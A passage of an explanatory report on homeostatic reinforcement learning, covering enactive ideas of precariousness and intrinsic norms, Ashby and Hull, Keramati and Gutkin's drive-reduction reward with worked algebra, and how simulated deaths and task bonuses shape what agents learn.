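# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and whether it gives trained agents something at stake

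## What it would mean for a trained agent to have something at stake

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains artificial agents, in simulation or in robots, by rewarding them for keeping their own internal conditions, such as stored energy, temperature or damage, close to a healthy value. Homeostasis is the regulation by which a living body keeps such conditions within limits it can survive. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined the two in 2011 as a theory of how animals learn to look after their bodies. Roboticists and AI researchers have since adopted the approach, some of them hoping that an agent built this way would have a stake of its own in how things turn out.

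Whether homeostatic reinforcement learning gives a trained agent something at stake is open to dispute. The agent might be sustaining itself, or it might be maximising another objective that its designer picked, such as a battery level instead of a game score.

### Agents, policies and rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a sensor reading, and produces an action. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, and a large set of numbers, the weights, fixes what it does. After each action a separate function returns a single number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the policy collects as much reward as possible over the long run, which in the usual formulation means maximising the sum

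r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. Training mostly runs in episodes: the agent starts from some initial situation, acts until a time limit or an ending condition, and starts over with whatever weights it has acquired so far.

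Reinforcement learning theory doesn't specify where the reward comes from. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that in standard models the designer normally chooses it in advance, more or less arbitrarily. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a walking robot might be rewarded for the metres it covers. If the signs were swapped, the same algorithm would just as readily train the chess program to lose. Once training is over, an engineer can delete the reward function without changing how the finished policy acts, because the reward is used only to update the policy during training.

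Much of this work is motivated by the complaint that success and failure make no difference to the agent. A chess program that has lost a thousand games is in no worse condition than one that has won a thousand. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, imagines a machine whose network recognises threatening dogs correctly 99 per cent of the time, but which does nothing to stop a threatening dog from damaging it. It completes its task while heading for its own destruction. Sims thinks such a machine lacks something central to basic intelligence, and that tests of this kind are better evidence of the designers' intelligence than of the machine's. That judgment depends on an intuition about the word "intelligent" which not everyone will share. Readers who don't share it can still accept the narrower point that the machine's accuracy is useful to somebody else rather than to the machine.

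Sims takes the complaint from the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open the question "whose goals?" They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should, like an organism, have a goal of self-preservation that ranks above its particular tasks. On their account, feelings are the mental expression of how life is going in the body, and they guide behaviour accordingly. In a passage that SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes, they write that nobody has designed today's robots to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. They look to soft robotics for bodies in which something like homeostasis could operate, and ask under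 what conditions machines might come "to care about what they do or think".

They hedge this carefully ("might", "potentially", "akin to"), and the proposal combines an engineering prediction with a claim about feeling. Machines with homeostasis might cope better across a range of environments without having any equivalent of feeling. A self-preservation goal also isn't the agent's own just because of its content, since an engineer can write "keep your battery full" into a reward function as easily as "win at chess".

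### Precariousness, adaptivity and intrinsic norms

Enactive philosophy offers an account of what would give an agent something at stake. This school of thought about mind and life grew out of the biology of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and it treats cognition as, at bottom, something a living body does to keep itself going.

Hans Jonas had already argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism persists only by continually replacing its matter. As Di Paolo summarises the argument in his review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, the organism needs a constant supply of matter but is not tied to any particular particles. Some things outside it therefore affect whether it continues and others do not, and Jonas locates the origin of value in that difference. He did not extend the point to machines, because a goal-seeking machine's purposes come from elsewhere and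 do not feed back into what constitutes the machine. Di Paolo leaves open whether an artificial system would have to metabolise to overcome this limitation.

The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A chemist can describe the scene completely in terms of membrane permeability, the viscosity of the fluid and the beat of the flagellum, but nothing in that description makes sucrose food. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, argues that sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium whose metabolism uses it to keep the bacterium alive. Without the bacterium, the sucrose gradient would still exist, but it would have no significance for anything. Varela therefore distinguishes the environment, as an observer describes it, from the system's world, which exists only together with the system.

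Bacterial swimming often depends on the metabolism it feeds, according to evidence cited in *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012). In some species, a chemical that excites the same sensors as a nutrient does not attract the cell if the cell cannot metabolise it. If an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the cell stops swimming towards that attractant but still swims towards the others. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these effects in a computer model in which a simplified metabolism modulates the swimming. For decades researchers modelled the swimming as if hunger had no bearing on it, and a sceptic could say that the bacterium is following a chemical reflex. That description fits better where a species swims in the same way whatever its metabolic state.

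Three terms make the idea more exact. The first is **precariousness**, which Di Paolo and Thompson define using the idea of one process enabling another. A process enables another if the second would stop without it. Unplugging an air conditioner reveals such a relation because temperature regulation stops, whereas turning down the thermostat only changes the temperature at which the room settles. In a living cell, enabling relations form a loop. The membrane holds the catalysts together so that metabolic reactions can proceed, and metabolism produces the parts that repair the membrane. A network is "operationally closed" if every process in it enables some other member and depends on some other member. It is also precarious if each process would run down without the network's support, whatever help came from outside. A process that external support alone could sustain is not precarious in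 this sense, however fragile it may look.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. In that respect it is more like the bacterium than a chess program is. But the room can fall to freezing without damaging the thermostat, because its continued existence doesn't depend on the temperature it controls. Someone else chose the setting, and the cold affects the people in the room.

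Precariousness is difficult to simulate. A programmer can add a function that makes a variable decay, but Di Paolo and Thompson object that precariousness is the lack of any property that would last on its own, and the computer reliably keeps the decay function running. They conclude that a computational model can approximate an autonomous system without being one, much as a fluid-dynamics model of a river is not a river. The concept of precariousness is also still being developed. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) divides it into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and works out how the three relate using a glider, a small moving pattern in the grid-based simulation called the Game of Life.

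**Adaptivity** is a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of its viability and to act to move away from them. Philosophers added it because precarious self-production either continues or stops, with no degrees in between. A bacterium swims up a sucrose gradient, and Thompson (2011) observes that more sucrose is better for it than less. Self-production alone cannot explain why more is better. The cell must also register conditions as improving or deteriorating while it is still alive, and regulate itself accordingly.

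An **intrinsic norm** is a standard of better and worse that comes from the system's own organisation, not from a designer or user. On the enactive account, the bacterium has one because its swimming helps to maintain the bacterium itself. The thermostat has a norm in the thin sense that 18 degrees can be wrong when the dial is set to 21, but the householder sets that norm.

### Ashby's essential variables and Hull's drives

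Homeostatic reinforcement learning borrows its mechanisms from older, less philosophical work. Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s, chose a Greek prefix meaning "similar" over one meaning "same" because the conditions he was describing vary. He put the normal daily range of human body temperature at 36.3 to 37.3°C. The body tolerates a much larger departure from this range on the cold side than on the hot. A fall to 24°C can be survivable, though it is far too cold for activity, while a temperature that stays at 42 or 43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells begin to coagulate. In *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue that Cannon, like Claude Bernard before him, cared about ranges because he was studying how the whole organism is maintained. The cyberneticists of the mid-twentieth century then narrowed the idea to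 negative feedback, in which a mechanism such as a thermostat measures one variable's distance from a set point and pushes it back. This narrower idea is easier to program.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of those cyberneticists, kept survival in his theory through what he called "essential variables". Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby, describes these as a closely related set of physiological variables strongly linked to survival, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake; an organism that lets them leave their viable limits faces disintegration. Ashby expressed survival mathematically in a passage reproduced in the online selection *Cybernetics*. He considers the set of all states in which a mouse counts as alive, that is, in which its essential variables lie within the assigned limits. The mouse survives a disturbance if the disturbance carries every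 state in the set to another state in the set. Defined this way, survival is equivalent to the stability of a set of states, and theorems about either apply to the other.

Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, out of four electrical units that fed current into one another. Its essential variables were the currents that varied with the positions of the units' needles. When a current passed its threshold, a relay changed the machine's internal connections, and the changes continued until all the currents stayed within bounds. The homeostat could therefore regain stability after someone rewired it. But its limits were essential because Ashby had declared them so, and a homeostat that never settled would have kept changing its settings for as long as it had power.

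The link to reward comes from the American psychologist Clark Hull, whose *Principles of Behavior* appeared in 1943. Hull defined a need as a departure of the body from its best state, and drive as what turns the need into motivated behaviour. According to a University of Idaho lecture, his principle of primary reinforcement is that if an animal responds to a stimulus and its need then decreases, the stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response again. Hull wavered over whether the reinforcer is the reduction of the need itself or of the stimuli that the need produces. An animal rarely has one without the other for long, but a robot with a faulty battery gauge easily can, because the reading can improve while the battery drains.

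Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns Hull's principle into a reward function. Drive is a number that grows as the internal variables move away from their set points, and the reward at each step is the amount by which that number has fallen. Yoshida and colleagues note that food therefore gives a hungry agent a positive reward and an overfed one a negative reward. The designer still chooses the set points and the shape of the drive, but doesn't have to score each meal.

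### Four grades of stake

"Having something at stake" can mean several things, depending on what a deviation does to the agent. The four grades described below are this report's own. The example for all four is an imaginary robot that sweeps a warehouse and has to find its way back to a charging dock. Its internal variable is battery charge, with a set point of 80 per cent and a lower viable bound of 10 per cent.

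Suppose first that the robot lives in a simulator where charge is only an input to the reward function. The reward drops as the charge moves away from 80 per cent, but the wheels turn as fast at zero charge as they did before. A robot that never finds the dock gets low rewards and keeps sweeping indefinitely. This is a **scored stake**, meaning that deviation only lowers the reward.

The programmer then adds a rule that the episode ends when the charge falls below 10 per cent. This is a **terminal stake**, and people who build such simulations usually call the ending a death. Its effect on the learning algorithm is to remove all later rewards from the total being maximised. If those rewards would have been positive, training pushes the policy strongly towards the dock. If they would have been mostly negative, ending early raises the total, and training can teach the policy to let the battery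 run down. In both cases, the simulator returns the robot to its starting point with a fresh battery and the same weights, and the algorithm still learns from the episode that ended.

With a **functional stake**, deviation from the set point impairs the agent's ability to sense, act or learn. When the robot's battery falls below 40 per cent, its camera image grows coarse and its wheels slow down. Below 20 per cent, the onboard computer suspends learning to save power. A robot that waits too long to recharge therefore has more trouble finding and reaching the dock. These impairments would remain even if the designer removed charge from the reward function. If the battery runs out, though, a technician can recharge the robot and the same policy will resume where it left off.

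The last grade is a **constitutive stake**, in which the policy ceases to exist unless the behaviour it produces keeps it going. Suppose the weights are stored in memory that loses its contents without power, no copy exists, and no technician will come. The policy then survives only if its behaviour brings the robot to the dock in time. If a technician changed the battery every evening, the memory would be just as perishable, but the policy's survival would depend on the technician, so the stake would not be constitutive. Backing up the weights would also turn a constitutive stake into a functional one, even if the weights and the robot's behaviour stayed the same.

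Even a constitutive stake does not make the robot precarious in the way a cell is. A cell's network of chemical reactions rebuilds its own membrane and catalysts. The robot's trips to the dock preserve one pattern in a memory chip, but they do not renew the chip, the wheels or the dock.

The grades also don't show who set the standard. In all four versions, an engineer chose to track the battery and chose 80 per cent. But in the last version, that figure can be wrong for the robot whatever the engineer intended. If sweeping the far end of the warehouse and returning takes 85 per cent of a full charge, a robot that sets out with the prescribed 80 per cent will earn full marks at the dock, then run out of charge on the way back and lose its weights.

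## Choosing the internal variables and turning deviation into reward

Before training, the designer of a homeostatic agent must choose its internal variables, set a healthy value for each, and decide how to combine deviations from those values into a single reward.

### Which variables, and a set point or a range

Simulations usually have a few variables with names like food, water and temperature. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of how the body's monitoring of itself might inform AI, lists more candidates for a robot: energy, strain on the actuators (the motors and joints that move the machine), heat load, accumulated internal cost and the agent's own uncertainty. Strain and heat are easy to justify, because an overheated motor burns out. Uncertainty is a less obvious choice, because a robot can be unsure of its surroundings while all its parts work.

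Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoceptive variables from telemetry. A battery reading that a robot only transmits to a maintenance desk is telemetry. The same reading becomes interoceptive if it encodes the robot's condition relative to the limits within which it can work, changes which actions the robot selects, and contributes to regulation over both short and long timescales. The signal can originate anywhere, so uncertainty can qualify. The condition about limits is the hard one to meet, because a designer can connect any number to action selection and declare some range of it viable, even if the robot could work just as well outside that range.

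The framework gives each variable a preferred range, possibly with soft edges, and a penalty that grows as the variable moves further outside it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), the fullest statement of the original theory, instead uses a single set point for each variable. The choice affects behaviour. A warehouse robot with a set point of 80 per cent charge loses reward both when it drifts to 75 and when it charges to 85, so training will push it to correct both. With a preferred range of 60 to 90 per cent, its charge can fall from 90 to 60 without changing its reward.

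The penalty can also be steeper on one side of a range than on the other. Keramati and Gutkin's formula treats equal deviations above and below the set point alike, so it cannot reflect the fact that the body tolerates cold better than heat. They leave more general penalty shapes to later work.

There is also some doubt about whether bodies have set points. On the "settling point" view, an animal has no stored target for its weight, which settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that such a system can be rewritten as one with a set point by defining an energy function that is lowest where the system settles and treating that function as the drive. Their mathematics then still applies, but having a set point becomes a very weak requirement, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also meets it.

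*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises the choice of variables in earlier neural networks with homeostatic features, including simulated light-seeking robots that recovered their behaviour after an experimenter inverted their visual field. The paper says designers instructed these systems to maximise or hold within a range "certain arbitrary values that were labeled 'homeostatic'". It argues that external conditions were not necessarily linked to those values, and that a system's actions had no consequences for its own operation.

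Man and colleagues' criticism fits the basic reward formula rather well, because the formula requires only that the regulated variable enter the reward. They did not aim it at homeostatic reinforcement learning, though, and they cite Keramati and Gutkin's article as an excellent example of reinforcement learning that takes homeostasis into account. Their own network avoids the fault by regulating its learning rate, so its mistakes can impair its learning.

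### The drive and the reward

Keramati and Gutkin collect the internal variables at a given moment into a list H = (h₁, h₂, …), with set points h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The drive is

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

In words, raise each deviation to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. The drive is zero when every variable is at its set point and positive otherwise. The reward for a step is, as before, the fall in drive:

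r = D(now) − D(next)

When n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. The original papers differ in small ways. The 2014 article gives m = n = 1 for the straight-line case and prints one inequality with the wrong sign. The 2011 paper that introduced the theory, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, gets both right but reverses the condition on the exponents. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues also give the straight-line case correctly, but they swap n and m. With n inside the sum and m as the root, the algebra requires n > m > 1.

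With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is short of food by 3 units and short of nothing else has a drive of √(3⁴) = 9. A meal that cuts the deviation to 2 lowers the drive to √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward for the meal is 5. If the agent is also short of water by 3 units, its drive is √(81 + 81) ≈ 12.7 before the meal and √(16 + 81) ≈ 9.8 after it, so the reward for the same meal is only about 2.9.

Keramati and Gutkin derive four general effects from the formula. Write d for the hunger deviation, k for the size of the meal and C for what the other needs contribute to the sum. While the agent stays below its set point, the meal earns

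r = (dⁿ + C)^(1/m) − ((d − k)ⁿ + C)^(1/m)

The reward rises with **dose** until the deviation reaches zero, because only the second term contains k and it shrinks as k grows. Beyond that point the agent is overfed and the reward falls. With n = 4, m = 2, a hunger deviation of 3 and no other needs, meals of 1, 2 and 3 units give rewards of 5, 8 and 9. Meals of 4, 6 and 7 units give rewards of 8, 0 and −7.

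**Competing needs** enter through C, which appears under both roots. Because m is greater than 1, the root flattens at larger values, so adding C to both terms brings their roots closer together. Thirst therefore lowers the reward for food. If m were 1, there would be no root, C would cancel, and thirst would not affect the reward.

**Deprivation** depends on how the slope of the drive changes. Differentiating (xⁿ + C)^(1/m) twice with respect to the deviation x gives an expression with the same sign as

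(n − 1)C + (n/m − 1)xⁿ

which is positive whenever n > m > 1. The drive therefore gets steeper further from the set point, and a meal of fixed size removes more drive from a hungrier agent. Going from 3 to 2 earns 5, whereas going from 2 to 1 earns only 3.

The same curvature produces **risk aversion**. Each extra unit within a meal adds less reward than the one before, so a certain portion gives more expected reward than a gamble with the same average portion. At a hunger deviation of 3, a sure meal of 1 unit gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between 2 units and nothing gives either 8 or 0, an average of 4.

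These effects match much of animal behaviour. In a progressive-ratio experiment, a rat has to work harder for each successive reward until it gives up. Keramati and Gutkin cite studies in which rats kept working longer when the rewards were bigger and when the rats had gone longer without food. They also cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But they chose the exponents to produce these effects, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

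The theory predicts that reward rises and then falls as meal size increases, whereas several rival models predict a linear rise. It also predicts that an animal used to pressing a lever for 1 gram of food will respond in a short burst when the portion suddenly drops to 0.125 gram. The animal waits as long as usual before pressing, then finds that one portion no longer brings it back to the set point. Older feedback models predict an immediate change to a steady, faster rate.

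An engineer has no rat data to match, so they can choose the exponents to set how the machine trades one need against another. With m = 1, a robot gets the same reward for recharging whether or not its motors are overheating, while with m = 2 it gets less reward when they are.

### Why maximising the reward minimises deviation

The main theorem of the theory is that a policy which collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps the agent's total deviation as small as possible. The proof is short. Call the drive at the start D₀, after one step D₁, and so on, and suppose that the path ends at the set point, where the drive is zero. The discounted reward along the path is

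(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Now collect the terms. D₁ occurs once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which makes −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ occurs as −γD₂ and γ²D₂, which makes −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Every later term follows the same pattern, and the last drive on the path contributes nothing because it is zero. The result is

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second bracket is the discounted total of the drive. Because D₀ is the same for every path from a given start, and 1 − γ is positive as long as γ is less than 1, the path with the most reward has the smallest discounted total.

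Suppose a single variable starts 3 units from its set point and moves one unit per step, with the drive equal to the deviation. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the set point gives a discounted drive of 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 and a discounted reward of 3 − 0.1 × 2.9 = 2.71. Moving one step further away first gives a discounted drive of about 9.05 and a discounted reward of about 2.10.

| Path of the deviation | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Reward at γ = 0.99 | Reward at γ = 1 |
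|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 3 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3 |

In the last column, the two paths earn the same total reward. Without discounting, an agent regains on the way back all the reward it lost on the way out, so even a path that reached a deviation of 1,000 before returning would earn 3. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking rewards keeps an animal's body stable only if the animal discounts future rewards, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount.

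In the reports that eLife published with Keramati and Gutkin's article, one referee called this argument bizarre. An animal that heats itself to 45°C doesn't survive to cool down, so it could never make the round trip that discounting is supposed to rule out. The referee thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin responded by withdrawing the suggestion that theirs was the only explanation and adding a simulation of an agent that knows nothing about which states are dangerous.

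In that simulation, the agent starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit up or down at each step. At first it moves at random, so the probability of taking z steps in the same direction is only 2^−z. It usually turns back before it has gone far, and by then it has learned that the outward steps were punishing. Keramati and Gutkin report that one agent never went more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units.

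They take this as a sign that their model avoids extreme states without having to experience them. It does show that long excursions are rare under this kind of learning. But nothing happened to the agent that reached 61, whereas an animal with a limit of 50 would have died. Simulations that end the episode when a variable crosses a limit are a more demanding test.

Because the theorem concerns a total over time, the agent can accept a deviation now to avoid a larger one later. A learned policy differs most from a thermostat in this respect. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to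 warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent trained on drive reduction learns the same response, since warming up early leaves it with less deviation over the following day than warming up only after its temperature falls.

### What the proof does not need

The derivation requires only a number D that has the same value at the start of the paths being compared and falls to zero at the end, so it applies whether or not D describes a body. Suppose a programmer has trained an agent to keep a variable called "glucose" at 5, where every step uses some up and certain squares of a grid restore it. If she only renames the variable "unread messages" throughout the program, the proof still holds. The learning algorithm receives the same observations and rewards, and if it starts from the same random seed, it ends with the same weights.

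The renaming shows that the reward formula alone doesn't make a variable a matter of survival. If the variable matters to the agent, it must be because of something the variable does besides determining the reward. The renaming doesn't show that homeostatic rewards are emptier than other rewards, because names make no difference to any computer program.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes homeostatic parameters as "not arbitrarily defined" but fundamental to the agent's viability and functioning. This is a sensible rule for choosing variables, but the reward function has the same form whether or not the designer follows it. The paper also has a more useful idea, vulnerability, which it defines as a circular causality in which the agent's homeostatic states affect its ability to regulate those same states. If low glucose slows the agent's legs, for example, it does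 so whatever the programmer calls the variable. The agent then has a functional stake in its glucose level, in addition to a reward that depends on it.

One of Keramati and Gutkin's referees raised a related worry in the first round of review at eLife, which rejected the article but reconsidered it after an appeal. The referee was unnamed but wrote "as the author of the free energy principle", which identifies him as the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He found it "a little self-evident" that optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions that minimise a cost over time, could be applied to homeostasis. Distance from a set point can serve as that cost. Friston thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis would give rise to optimal control. He also objected to n, m and the discount factor as arbitrary parameters that weakened the claim that the theory identifies the best behaviour.

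Keramati and Gutkin agreed that the two theories were closely connected. The free energy principle holds that organisms act to minimise surprise, a measure of how improbable their present state is for a creature of their kind. Keramati and Gutkin equated drive with surprise, so that evolution has made an animal unlikely to be found in a state far from its set point. They also placed the theories at different levels, with Friston's describing what an organism computes and theirs describing an algorithm, with an explicit reward, by which it might do so. This is a fair account of how the theories differ, but it doesn't explain why a system that maintains itself should maximise reward.

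A referee in the second round observed that the definition of drive already assumes the link between reward and stability that the article claims to prove. The authors responded by adding "Within this framework" before the claim in their abstract. Another referee drafted a paragraph for them that called the same link "an important and non-trivial result". Both referees had a point. The algebra takes three lines and follows directly from the definitions, but it also shows that an engineer can use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to regulate a body, even though the algorithm wasn't designed as a regulator.

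### How reward and stability come apart

The equivalence holds only if the reward exactly equals the reduction in drive. An agent that misjudges how a meal will affect its internal variables, or that gets reward from the meal for some other reason, can collect a lot of reward while those variables settle at the wrong values.

Animals seem to judge food and drink partly by taste. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and provided a yellow one. For some birds the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for others it sent the same amount into the stomach through a tube. The birds that received water by mouth soon switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst passed. Those that received it by tube never adopted the yellow key, although the water relieved their need just as well.

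Keramati and Gutkin account for this by computing the reward from an estimate of the meal's effect, based on its taste and smell, while the internal state changes by the true amount. The theorem still holds if the estimate is right on average, but not if it is biased. With a biased estimate, saccharin will remain rewarding because it tastes nourishing, even though it contains no calories.

They model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for eating it, whatever the agent's needs. The consequences are easiest to see with a quadratic drive, meaning that the drive is the square of the deviation, as it is in the n = 4, m = 2 example when there is only one need. Let x be the agent's distance above its set point and K the food's nutritional content. Then

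r = x² − (x + K)² + T = −2Kx − K² + T

and a little rearranging gives

r = −2K(x − T/(2K)) − K²

Without the bonus, the reward would be −2Kx − K². Adding the bonus is equivalent to subtracting T/(2K) from x, so the agent behaves exactly as if its set point had moved up by T/(2K). With K = 1 and a bonus of 4, it defends a level 2 units above the original set point. If the food is four times as nourishing and the bonus is the same, the shift is half a unit. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that started 50 units short settled at the set point on ordinary food and above it on tasty food with the same calories. Given a choice between the two, it preferred the tasty food and still overshot the set point.

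This result matters to anyone who wants a homeostatic robot to do some work as well, because payment for the work is also a bonus unrelated to the robot's needs. Candia-Rivera proposes the reward

r = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

where the cost adds up the deviations of the internal variables from their preferred ranges and λ sets how heavily it counts. The review suggests that this may ensure that success at the task cannot compensate for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone doesn't secure that. If the weighted cost of running the motors dangerously hot is 50 and the task pays 60, training will favour running them hot. The designer would need a cost that grows without limit near the danger point, or a rule that forbids crossing it.

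Adding a task reward to the drive-reduction reward makes the trade-off even easier to get wrong. By the equation in the proof, each unit of drive that the agent tolerates amounts to a penalty of only 1 − γ per step, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A task that rewards the agent with 0.02 per step for staying one unit away from the set point will therefore keep it there permanently.

### Reward shaping and continuous time

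The factor 1 − γ also explains a connection that Yoshida and colleagues mention in their review, to a technique known as reward shaping. Shaping adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn faster, and Andrew Ng analysed in 1999 how to do so without changing which policy is best. The drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The discounted sum of the part in square brackets over a long future reduces to the drive at the start, which is the same for every policy, so this part favours none of them. As a shaping term, it gives the agent prompt feedback for moving in the right direction. The remaining part is a penalty for being away from the set point, and it alone determines which policy is best. At γ = 1 this penalty vanishes, so the direct path and the detour tie.

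In the original theory, the internal state stays where it is when the agent does nothing, so an agent that had reached its set point could stop acting forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, replaced this with internal variables that drift all the time, and replaced separate steps with continuous time. The reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling. Integration by parts then gives

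value = D(now) + ln(γ) × (discounted future drive)

Since γ is below 1, its natural logarithm is negative, so maximizing reward still means minimizing drive. The logarithm takes the place of −(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 the two are close, at −0.105 and −0.1. The path no longer has to end at the set point, but the internal variables must stay bounded so that discounting makes the distant future negligible.

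The agent in this version also has to learn how its own body works. It trains one neural network to predict how its internal state and surroundings will change, and another to estimate future drive from its present situation. The designers supply the drive function from the start, so the agent doesn't have to learn what is good for it.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran such an agent in a square enclosure with two hidden resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent began with very little of either, and while it explored, both levels fell below zero, which they call a "shock state". After 6,000 iterations the agent was just beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 the second was nearing its set point too. By 14,000 the agent's behaviour had stabilised, and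 it walked directly between the two supplies.

The simulated agent's levels of the two resources could fall below zero, which is impossible for food in an animal's body, and it kept exploring until it found more. Its two kinds of fatigue did restrict it: past certain thresholds it could no longer run, then no longer walk, and lack of sleep eventually left sleeping as its only option. But the drive depended only on the two resources, so fatigue carried no reward of its own.

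### One learner or one for each need

The drive formula merges all the needs into one number before learning begins. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested keeping them separate until the agent has to act, in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. It had to learn within a single episode of 30,000 steps.

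One version of the agent had a single network trained on the combined drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. The other, modular version had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own need. At every step, each small network scored the four possible moves, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score across the networks. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable weights, so size could not explain the modular agent's advantage.

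The single learner needed a period of random movement at the start, and it did better as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened that period, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners while making only 1 per cent of its moves at random. The proposed explanation is that pursuing one need also makes the agent explore for the others. When thirst outweighs the other needs, the agent visits parts of the grid that the hunger network would not have chosen, and that network learns what is there. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, a 2023 article by the same researchers, suggests that such principles may explain why people have so often been described as made up of several selves.

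In another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered, halfway through training. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner's regulation broke down without a clear recovery. The researchers had expected separate modules to be less sensitive to changes in features irrelevant to their own variables.

Another possible cause is the way the drive is calculated. A level of 20 is 15 units from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. With that amount permanently under the square root, a meal that cuts another need's deviation from 3 to 2 gives the single learner a reward of about 0.14 instead of 5.0. This is an extreme case of competing needs, in which one need that cannot be met removes nearly all the reward for meeting the others. The modular agent avoids this problem because each module's reward leaves out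 the other needs. A single learner rewarded with the sum of four separate drives would avoid it too, and comparing that learner with the modular agent would show how much of the benefit comes from having several networks. The fixed level had no other effect on the agent's body, which could move around the grid as well as before.

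## Training an agent through simulated deaths

Many simulations end the episode when an internal variable leaves its viable bounds. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal this way. It moves around a walled field containing red and blue food, and it has two nutrient levels, each with a set point of 0 and bounds at −1 and 1. In the basic version, both levels fall by 0.00015 per step, a step lasts a twentieth of a second, and each ball of food raises one level by 0.1. An animal that starts at the set point and never eats will starve after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time, and an animal can also die of overeating.

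After a death, the program starts a new episode with both nutrient levels drawn at random from within a sixth of a unit of the set point. The neural network carries over unchanged. Ten copies of the field run in parallel under the same network and together supply up to 300,000 steps of experience for each round of updates. If none of the first animals found any food, about 40 would starve before the first update. Training lasts 500 rounds, or up to 150 million steps, which is 87 days of simulated time.

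Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much future reward will follow from each situation. They add the reward for the current step to the estimate for the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ. When an episode ends in death, there is no next situation, so the algorithm uses zero for that estimate. Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on the reward the agent would have received by staying alive.

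### When the reward favours dying

The simplest homeostatic reward is a penalty equal to the drive, −D at every step. Suppose an agent can stay alive indefinitely at a drive of 2, or die on the next step by crossing a bound at a drive of 5. With γ = 0.9, staying alive earns −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 − …, which adds up to −20, while dying earns −5. An algorithm that maximises this reward will train the agent to die, although the designer meant the penalty to keep it healthy.

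The drive-reduction reward reverses the preference, because an agent that stays at a drive of 2 earns 0 at every step, while one whose drive rises from 2 to 5 and who then dies earns −3.

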